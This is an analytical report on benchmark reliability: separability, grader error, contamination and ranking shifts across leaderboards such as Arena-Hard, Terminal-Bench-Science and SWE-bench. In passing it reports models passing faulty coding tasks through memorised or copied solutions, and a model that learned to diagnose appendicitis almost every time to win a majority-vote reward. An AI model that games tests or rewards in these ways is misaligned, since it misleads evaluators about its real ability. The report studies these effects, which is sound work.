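Real users wrote the prompts in both sets, and the sets are the same size, so neither realism nor the number of prompts can explain the difference. The selected prompts were more specific, more complex and more technical. Real requests include many like "hi", which hardly test a model.

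The percentages and correlations are consistent with a comparison of ten models, which form 45 pairs. If so, the selected prompts separated 39 pairs, only five more than the random prompts. Selection improved the order of the models more than it improved separation. Confident agreement scores a pair +1 if the benchmark and the human voters both separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate it. The low score for random prompts implies that the judge confidently put at least six pairs in the opposite order from the voters.

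The experiment shows that real prompts can separate models clearly even when the separation is dubious. It doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the score GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt combined difficulty with six other qualities. In a separate check, Li and colleagues drew 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B more often as the score rose, and two other pairs of unequal models showed the same trend.

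The models were from 2023 and early 2024, and many were far apart in ability, so the 87.4% figure does not show how well these prompts would separate today's top models. Many later realistic benchmarks ask for finished work, such as a change to a program or a data analysis, instead of a chat reply.

### What the judge contributes

Changing the judge affected Arena-Hard's ranking much more than its separability. These are the results on the same prompts:

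| Judge | Pairs separated | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 89.5% | 0.97 |

As a judge, Llama 3 70B separated nearly as many pairs of models as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its ranking agreed much less with human voters. A judge with a consistent bias favours the same models every time, which counts as separation.

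Style is one such bias. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted the scores for reply length and the use of headings, bold text and lists, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. The adjustment hardly changed separability, which was 86.8% afterward.

The judge may also score models from its own developer too highly. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, OpenAI's models ranked slightly higher on average than they did with human voters, and Anthropic's ranked lower. Combining GPT-4-Turbo's judgments with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced this bias.

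### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science runs automatic tests on the files an agent produces instead of using a model as a judge, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Scientists contributed tasks from their own research, such as classifying how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain or using a simulation to find a crack in a structure. Terminal-Bench, the project behind it, received 920 proposals, approved 464, and included 70 tasks in the first release in August 2026.

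The call for contributions to Terminal-Bench's science tasks set a target of 10–20% solved by leading models at release. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 5, solved 30%. Every model also tested on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a more general test of computer work, scored at least 10 points lower on the science tasks. Yet the developers report that the two benchmarks distinguish between systems about equally well. The harder science tasks lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by similar amounts, so Claude Opus 5 led by 7.6 points on those tasks and by 8.1 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

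By October, Artificial Analysis had measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra, 59% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra's 4-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is half the standard error of their difference, which is 8.2 points. GPT-6 Astra's 29-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is 3.6 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. By the simple formula, two models scoring near the leaders' level must differ by about 16 points for 70 tasks to separate them, and a 4-point difference would require about 1,140 tasks.

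Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page from a company that supports the benchmark, gives higher scores and smaller errors for the same two models, 68.1% ± 3.2 and 63.3% ± 3.3. Each model attempted every task three times, and the errors match what you get by treating all 210 attempts as independent. This probably understates the error, because repeating a task provides less information than trying a new one. If all three attempts at each task always had the same result, GPT-6 Astra's error would be 5.6 points, so the true figure is probably between 3.2 and 5.6. Even with the smaller errors, the 4.8-point lead is only about one standard error of the difference.

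A paired comparison could be more precise, because both models attempted the same tasks. The 4.8-point lead amounts to 10 successful attempts out of 210. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded one more time than Claude Opus 5.5 on each of ten tasks and the models tied on the other 60, the lead would be 3.4 standard errors. If GPT-6 Astra did better by one attempt on each of 30 tasks, worse by one on each of 20, and tied on the other 20, the same lead would be 1.4 standard errors. The averages are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires the task-by-task results.

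Splitting the score by field leaves too few tasks in each field for the results to be much use. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads in four of the five fields and Claude Opus 5.5 leads in the physical sciences. The widest gap is in the Earth sciences, where GPT-6 Astra leads by 79.2% to 62.5%. But that field has only eight tasks, and by the simple formula the lead is about three quarters of a standard error.

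### FrontierCode 2.0

Programming exam questions usually require a short piece of code, while tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, require a change to a real open-source project. An attempt scores zero if it has any fault that would stop the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, from merging it. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 132 private tasks three times.

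Claude Opus 5.5 scores 46%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tie for second at 42%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 28%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 6.1 points for the difference between 46% and 42%, so Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the second-place models is about 0.7 standard errors. Its 18-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 3.1 standard errors.

The three-way tie is as informative as the lead. GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 per task on Artificial Analysis's full set of tests, compared with $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra, but these results give no evidence that Astra is better at this kind of programming.

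As with the writing benchmarks, the formula may overstate the error somewhat if attempts can earn partial marks. In the original version of the benchmark, from June 2026, an attempt without a blocking fault received a weighted score for the remaining criteria. But a 4-point lead would be significant only if the error were about a third of the formula's figure.

By the simple formula, confirming a lead of 46% to 42% takes about 1,180 tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the effort for the original version at 40 hours per task. At that rate, creating 1,180 tasks would take about 47,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work for one person.

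### When the grader is wrong

A realistic task can be done well or badly in many ways, so it is harder to mark than an exam answer. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked at code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR adds that the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they could not revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would.

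If a grader wrongly passes a share f of the bad results and wrongly fails a share m of the good ones, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − f − m)

as long as f and m are the same for both models. Suppose that 60% of a model's changes pass the tests, that half of those are good, and that the tests never reject a good change. Then 30% of all the changes are good, and the tests pass 30 of every 70 bad ones, so f is 43%. At that error rate, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 5.7. Separating the models would take about three times as many tasks, if the variance stayed the same.

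Grader errors can also hide a difference completely. If two models each pass the tests 60% of the time, but maintainers would accept two thirds of one model's passing changes and one third of the other's, their true success rates are 40% and 20%. Their test scores are still tied, and adding more tasks graded the same way would only measure those scores more precisely. A more realistic grading standard, such as whether maintainers would accept the change, would separate the models on the same tasks.

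Cognition reports that the original FrontierCode wrongly passed solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark. If that rate fell from 20% to 3.8%, for example, the measured gap between two models would rise from 80% to 96% of the true gap.

Terminal-Bench-Science reduces grader error partly by accepting only tasks whose output a program can check. Its call for contributions excluded open-ended work such as generating hypotheses or reviewing literature. This restriction makes scores more reliable but leaves out some of the judgement that Epoch AI's reports found models to be weak at.

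### Agent software, effort and cost

A score on a realistic benchmark reflects both the model and the software that runs it, which gives the model its tools and passes the results back. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science in OpenAI's table but 40% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. That difference is about three times GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5. Random variation between runs could explain some of it, but differences in set-up probably matter too.

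On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. This is a reasonable way to compare the two products, but it is less useful for comparing the models because the software may explain part of the gap.

The effort setting can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's overall index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much per task. A comparison at maximum effort may therefore be a poor guide for a customer who plans to use a cheaper setting.

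The resources a task provides can also change how models rank. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, had agents learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. Claude Fable 5 did best when it could request only a few scores. At the largest budget, it levelled off at around the performance of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Girit and colleagues designed this simplified task because long agent tasks are expensive and their results vary widely between runs. An agent makes many partly random choices, and an early one can change the rest of the attempt. They observe that this variance is often high in the tasks that produce the complex behaviour researchers want to study.

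Repeated runs reduce the noise, but they are expensive. Three attempts at each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science cost about $5,000 for GPT-6 Astra and $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, whereas Li and colleagues could test a model on Arena-Hard for about $20. Three attempts at each of the 1,140 tasks needed to confirm a 4-point lead would cost about $81,000 per model at GPT-6 Astra's rate of roughly $24 per attempt.

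## What happens to model rankings when a benchmark is replaced

Replacing a leaderboard's old tests with harder and more realistic ones can change the order of models as well as the gaps between them. Whether the new order should be treated as correct depends on why the models rose or fell.

### Reasons for a new order

| Reason | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The new test resolves a tie | Two models near 95% on the old test score 60% and 50% on harder questions of the same kind | The old gap was within chance error and the new one isn't |
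| The new test measures a different skill | Programming tasks replace science questions | Both gaps are significant, point in opposite directions and reappear with fresh questions |
| Some models had prepared for the old test | A developer trained its model on the old questions | That model drops on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, while others don't |
| The new test is noisier | 70 tasks replace 2,000 questions | The new order changes again with a different sample of tasks |
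| The scoring changed | New software reads the answers differently | Rescoring the same answers by the old rules restores the old order |

The reasons that rankings change with a new benchmark can be hard to tell apart. If Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from Epoch AI's own work is real, the tasks may have revealed a difference in general ability that ordinary benchmarks missed, or they may need a skill that those benchmarks don't test.

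Contamination means that a benchmark's own questions or answers were in a model's training data. Training for the test means training a model on the same kind of question, as students practise with past papers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) say in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training for the test isn't cheating, but show that it still distorts comparisons between models. Either could explain why some models' scores dropped on GSM1k.

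Scoring rules can affect model rankings even when two benchmarks test the same subject. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test models on rating software vulnerabilities and identifying who carried out a cyberattack. Their rankings of the same ten models had a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for the first task and 0.24 for the second. Two random orderings of ten models typically have a tau within about 0.25 of zero, so the rankings agreed barely more than chance. The benchmarks also differ in how they extract a model's answer and whether they accept alternative names for an attacker. Scoring is therefore a plausible cause of the disagreement, but confirming this would require rescoring the same answers.

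### Why similar models swap places

Models of similar ability swap places easily, even on two tests that measure exactly the same skill. Suppose that a score is a model's ability plus a random error, and that the errors on the two tests are independent and equally large. The correlation between the tests is then

correlation = ability variance / (ability variance + error variance)

With an error variance of 0.05 on both tests, the result depends on which models one compares:

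| Models compared | Ability variance | Error variance | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | about 10% |
| Only the top models | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | about 33% |

(The last column assumes that abilities and errors follow a bell curve.) Both rows use the same two tests, which measure the same ability. The correlation falls only because the top models are close together in ability, an effect called range restriction. Low agreement between two tests on the top models therefore doesn't show that the tests measure different things.

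One can correct for this by estimating each test's reliability, which is the correlation one would expect between it and an equivalent test of the same length:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Among the top models in the example, each test has a reliability of 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.5 by this reliability gives a corrected correlation of 1, so noise explains all of the disagreement between the tests. If each reliability had been 0.9, the corrected correlation would have been only 0.56, and noise would have explained very little of the disagreement.

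*BenchBrowser* (2026) uses a similar check. The researchers retrieved questions that seemed relevant to an existing benchmark and compared the model rankings they produced with the benchmark's own. They also drew two separate random samples from the benchmark, each as large as the retrieved set, and compared the rankings from those. On most tasks the two random samples produced similar rankings, while the retrieved questions produced a different order, so small sample size couldn't explain the difference.

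Rankings look more stable when a single test is resampled. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which introduces an 899-question test, reports that random halves of the test ranked the top ten models almost as the full test did, with an average tau of 0.89. The leader stayed first at least 94% of the time. But every question in each half is also in the full test. If all 899 questions were replaced with new ones, a model's score would typically change about 1.4 times as much as it does between the full test and a random half. Even with the existing questions, the researchers say they can't distinguish models whose scores are less than roughly 2 points apart.

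Chance also makes old leaders likely to drop in the rankings. The top model on a leaderboard usually got there partly because the questions happened to suit it. That luck won't carry over to a new test, so the model's lead will tend to shrink even if the new test measures the same ability and is no harder.

### Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known reshuffle came in June 2024, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, replaced all six benchmarks it used to rank models. It had tested about 7,400 models on the old set, which included MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The new set consisted of MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, and IFEval, which tests how well models follow exact instructions. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the change.

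That is the largest move, not a typical one, and counting places is a poor way to measure change when many models have similar scores. If 100 models were spread evenly over 10 points, a one-point change would move a model ten places. The order was more stable at the top. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* lists five of the old top ten as relatively stable, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which took the first two places on the new leaderboard.

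Hugging Face gave three reasons for the replacement. The old tests had become too easy, some contained errors, and some newer models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which had found their way into training sets. However, it also changed the scoring. The old leaderboard averaged plain percentages, and the new one first converts each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

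normalised score = 100 × (score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Normalising scores for guessing can reverse the order of two models without any change in their answers. Suppose model A scores 0% on a test with written answers and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. The plain averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. After normalisation, A's 52% becomes 4, and B's 40%, which is below the guessing level, becomes 0. The averages are then 2 and 5, so B leads. Normalisation also gives more weight to tests with few options, because each percentage point above the guessing level on a two-option test counts double.

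A fault in the old scoring moved some models much further. On GSM8K, the old software ignored everything after a colon in a model's output, which penalised models that wrote out their reasoning. Several models, mostly from 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but did well on the new mathematics test. If such a model should have scored 60% on GSM8K, the fault lowered its average over six tests by 10 points. Its later rise would then be mainly due to the corrected error rather than the harder questions.

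Other models scored high on GSM8K but almost zero on the new mathematics test. Contamination could explain this, but so could the new test's greater difficulty or strict answer format. Hugging Face also noticed that some chat models did worse at mathematics than the models they were built from, apparently because their answers had become too wordy.

The new tests also added noise. Most models were close to guessing on GPQA, and few did better than guessing on MuSR, so much of the ranking on those two tests was luck. Yet MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores were reasonably correlated with the old MMLU scores. Harder questions alone therefore can't explain the overall reshuffle, including the 59-place shift.

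### The Artificial Analysis index

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. The index combines nine tests into one score. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose internal parameters the public can download, had been 3 points behind the leader. In the new version it was 12 points behind, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. (Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32.)

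Difficulty was only one of the things that changed:

- The company added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and dropped three tests, among them SciCode, a test of scientific programming.
- It replaced three tests with revised versions, including HLE-Diamond and the hard subset of CritPt v2.
- It set new weights, with a quarter of the index each for office work, programming, science and general ability.
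- Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the index.
- Both added tests use strict marking.

Three of the nine tests account for most of the new gap. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond and 16 on CritPt. These tests have weights of 15%, 10% and 10%, so if the index is a plain weighted average, they contribute about 8.5 of the 12 points. On the more general Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi scores highest of all the models, at 67%. Leaving out the science tests or giving them less weight would have made the gap much smaller.

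Making the questions private could also have widened the gap, if open-weight models had gained more from seeing public ones. It's impossible to tell from the published scores whether this happened, because the company changed the questions and made them private at the same time.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose by 20 points between its lowest and highest effort settings in version 4.3, and by 29 points in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range doubled from 10 points to 20. Contamination is unlikely to explain these wider ranges, because a model has the same training data at every effort setting. The simplest explanation is that the new tasks reward longer reasoning more. If the new index had stretched all differences between models by the same factor, between 1.5 and 2, the open-weight gap would have grown from 3 points to only 4.5 to 6. The rest of the increase must come from something that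 affects open-weight models in particular, or from error in the two gaps.

The index is also not precise enough to rank its leaders. GPT-6 Astra scores 57, one point behind Claude Opus 5.5. By the simple formula, chance variation in just four of the tests (FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt and HLE-Diamond) gives the difference between them a standard error of about 1.9 points. Repeated runs lower the true figure somewhat, and the other five tests raise it.

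Artificial Analysis points out that no model leads on every test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads three, GPT-6 Astra two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full one each. This is weak evidence that the models specialise, because luck would produce nearly the same pattern. If six models were equally good at everything, nine tests would have about five different leaders on average, and with ten equal models there would be about six. Some of the actual leads are well within chance error, such as 63% against 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Two models that each led the other by a significant margin on different tests would be better evidence of specialisation.

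### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Developers have twice had to reconsider their main test of programming ability. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. Hidden tests check the change. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed sound, which became SWE-bench Verified.

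In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which made it unclear whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem report never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name failed.

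That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the record was already close to that.

A model can pass a faulty problem if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the record. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task.

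Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but one has memorized the solutions to 31 of the faulty problems and the other to 10. The first would lead by 4.2 points. If both had memorized 31, they would tie, though the test would overstate their ability. OpenAI's evidence shows that all three models had seen some solutions, but not how much this raised each model's score.

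OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both shares are lower than the 42% of FrontierMath problems with errors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

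The record score of 80.3% is suspiciously high given those faults. Some broken tasks are too lenient, because their tests let incomplete solutions pass. Excluding these, roughly 24% of tasks in both of OpenAI's counts have faults that should make it hard for a correct solution to pass. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 76%. Unless the reviewers were too strict, the best model must have passed some of them by guessing the unstated requirements or by finding out what they were. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

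The replacement had faults similar to the original's because both benchmarks took their tasks from changes that programmers had made to real projects. Programmers write the accompanying tests to check one particular change, not to recognise every valid solution. If two models swapped places between Verified and Pro, one might be better at longer tasks, but the models might also have seen different solutions or happened to guess different unstated requirements.

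### Replacements that keep the order

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Many people suspected that developers had tuned their models to the old images, which had been in use for nearly a decade. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models with the highest accuracy on the old images were nearly always the best on the new ones too.

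Models that did better on the old images led by even more on the new ones. If the best models had owed their lead to tuning to the old images, it should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which would also explain the wider gaps. The experiment covered a wide range of models, so range restriction had little effect.

This result shows that a large drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean the old ranking was wrong. It doesn't show that language model rankings would hold up equally well, because the image models learned from a fixed set of training images, while developers of language models choose their own training data and can include practice questions for a particular benchmark.

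*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested whether a model ranking stays similar when real events replace simulated ones. In the simulation, models forecast how a change, such as adding evening staff, would affect a bank's call centre. Siddiqui and Perera then gave 12 models disguised descriptions of 33 changes that real organisations had made and compared the models' forecasts with the actual results. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The same five models took the top five places in both, and the same three came last.

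The order of the models in between is much less certain. Those ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had nearly equal scores, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from second place to fifth. A test for any difference among the models on the real changes gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.50 to 0.92, which accounts for chance in the choice of real changes but not in the simulation. Without the two changes from a US bank, the correlation falls to 0.73.

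Part of the agreement may come from a shared scoring rule. Both tests give higher scores to narrow ranges that contain the true result, so a model that estimates its own uncertainty well does well on both. That skill is different from predicting the size of an effect.

The simulation put 89% of model pairs in the same order as the real changes, while LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a popular leaderboard, did so for 60% of 55 pairs. With only 11 models, 60% is not clearly better than chance. This comparison was made after the results were known, but it is still a reason to be wary of using a general ranking to choose a model for a specialised job.

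### Tests that measure something else

Two tests rank models more similarly when their content overlaps more. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared machine translations of MMLU with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It used 29 models with a wide range of ability, from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion. Rank agreement (tau) was as high as 0.89 for tests based on school and university subjects, which MMLU also covers, but only 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events.

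A tau of 0.89 means that two tests rank about 6% of model pairs in opposite order, while 0.51 means about 25%. With so many questions and such different models, chance is unlikely to explain most of that difference. The obvious explanation is that SwedishFacts tests knowledge of Sweden, but it is also the only one of the tests that requires written answers, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

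An old test and its replacement can rank models similarly even if both are poor guides to the work that matters. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) studied four tests of common sense that other researchers had revised to remove or reword bad questions. For three of the four, the revised version ranked 23 models much as the original did. Some of this agreement was inevitable because of shared questions. GoldenSwag, for example, consists of about 1,500 questions filtered from HellaSwag.

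They then used both versions to predict how models would rank on eight other tasks that require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a person falsely believes. Between a common-sense test and one of these tasks, models moved about six places on average when ranked by accuracy, and six to seven by another common measure. If the 23 models were ordered randomly on the other task, they would move about 7.7 places on average. The common-sense tests therefore predicted a model's place on a typical task only a little better than chance, and the revised versions did no better than the originals.

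Noise explains some of this, because the eight tasks have between 31 and about 200 questions each. With 31 questions, the standard error of a single score can be as large as 9 points. But WinoGrande, one of the original tests, had a correlation of 0.88 with the task on false beliefs, so a short task can agree well with a benchmark. Some correlations with a task about implied meaning were significantly negative. Random error pulls correlations towards zero and wouldn't make them reliably negative, so the tasks must also differ in what they measure.

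Of the revisions, only WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, changed the model rankings. Its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. If the rewording had removed a misleading shortcut, the new ranking should predict related tasks better. So a change in rankings doesn't by itself show that a benchmark has improved.

The study tested open-weight models from 2022 to 2024 and scored each one by the probability it assigned to each answer option, not by the text it wrote. The results may differ for current models that reason before they answer.

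### Giving every model the same preparation

If rankings differ between benchmarks because some models have had more training for certain tests, giving every model the same training for each test should make the rankings more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before testing the models on a benchmark, they gave each one extra training, called fine-tuning, on the same practice questions for that benchmark.

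Zhang and colleagues found that the average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. The share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12% once the models had the same preparation, even though the questions and the skills they tested stayed the same.

Earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers adjusted for training on the test task, the relationship between computation and score was the same for both groups, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The newer models' apparent advantage had come from practice with MMLU-style questions.

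Fine-tuning requires suitable practice questions, and the choice of questions affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on four different practice sets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. In March 2026 they proposed a method that needs no practice set, only one question with a known answer and the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It has two stages:

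1. The model attempts the one question many times, and the training program rewards correct answers. This teaches the model what kind of answer the test expects.
2. The model answers each of the benchmark's questions 32 times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

The second stage works only if the most common answer is usually right. On a set of medical cases, one model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because an answer only had to match the model's most common answer to earn the reward.

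The models are trained on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. To check whether this gave them an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Rankings became more consistent here too. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but MathQA is multiple-choice, and the correlation between their model rankings was only 0.58 before the two-stage training. It rose to 0.91 afterwards. The rankings from GSM8K and a test in a similar format agreed well both before and after the training. This is what one would expect if familiarity with the format had caused most of the disagreement between GSM8K and MathQA.

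The same preparation also removed most of the gap between basic models and versions that developers had specially trained to reason. On published scores, the specially trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led it by 27 points on average, and this lead almost vanished. With a small Llama model, the change on MATH-500 was even larger:

| Model | Published score | After equal preparation |
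|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Specially trained version | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Gap | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

By the simple formula, the remaining gap is 1.8 standard errors. The test no longer clearly separates these two models, though it once seemed to do so overwhelmingly, because it had mostly measured whether a model was used to answering such questions. However, models that had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead, which suggests that they had gained more than familiarity with the test.

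Whether to use the ranking from before or after equal preparation depends on how the model will be used. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready for use. Someone who wants to use a model as it comes should care that the basic Llama model solves almost nothing, but for someone who plans to fine-tune a model for a particular job, its performance afterwards matters more. Equal preparation also doesn't undo contamination, because a model that has memorised a test's answers will still be able to reproduce them after more training.

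These experiments suggest that unequal preparation is a major reason benchmarks disagree, at least for the open models tested. They don't show how much it contributes to the reshuffles among today's leading models. Outsiders usually can't retrain those models in this way, and their developers have already given them extensive practice at many kinds of task. The version without practice questions also doesn't suit coding, where correct solutions can look quite different and the most common one isn't a reliable guide. Wang and Heckel have not tried it on multi-step agent tasks, which now make up much of the Artificial Analysis index.

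## Ways to recover differences without writing a harder test

Giving every model the same preparation changed their rankings on the same questions. Other methods also get more information from existing questions, which is useful because a single FrontierCode task takes 40 hours to write. A tester can choose questions to suit each model, combine results from several benchmarks, or record how close a model came to the right answer. These methods don't make the questions harder, so they help only if the models' answers still differ in some way.

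### Adaptive testing

Some computerised exams for people choose each question based on the answers so far, giving a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Skipping questions that are far too easy for a model saves time with little loss of precision.

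To estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter curve to the results of 102 models on Hugging Face's old leaderboard, separately for each of its six benchmarks. A new model then takes the test in these steps:

1. It answers a fixed first item.
2. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far.
3. The program picks the unused item with the most information at that ability.
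4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has answered a set number of items. Its final score is the ability estimate, not the percentage of right answers.

The researchers tried this on six models with between 2.8 billion and 65 billion parameters. For each model, they used 61 to 94 checkpoints published by its developers. These are copies saved during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

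If training keeps improving a model, its score on a useful test should keep rising. Hofmann and colleagues therefore measured saturation by the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. A value of 1 means that the score rose at every checkpoint, and lower values mean that it levelled off or fluctuated. (They ignored the sign of the correlation, so a score that fell steadily would also get 1.) These are the averages across models and benchmarks:

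| Items | Random items, percentage score | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Percentage scores on the full benchmarks gave 0.85, so 50 well-chosen items tracked training about as well as thousands did. In the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on 500 random HellaSwag items hardly improved, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising.

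Item selection helps most when the test is short. With 500 items, most of the improvement comes from replacing the percentage score with an ability estimate. When two models answer the same items, the two-parameter version ranks them by the total discrimination of the items each one solved, so an item with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as one with 0.5. This reduces the influence of faulty items, many of which have low discrimination. Adaptive selection also picks fewer faulty items. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

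Hofmann and colleagues also report that adaptive scores fluctuated much less between checkpoints, with a total variation of 4.9 for 500 adaptively chosen items against 23.8 for the full benchmarks. The 23.8 figure is questionable, because 500 random items gave only 10.2 and a full benchmark should be less noisy than a sample from it. The measure divides by the change in score between the first and last checkpoints, so a few runs that ended near where they began could have inflated the average.

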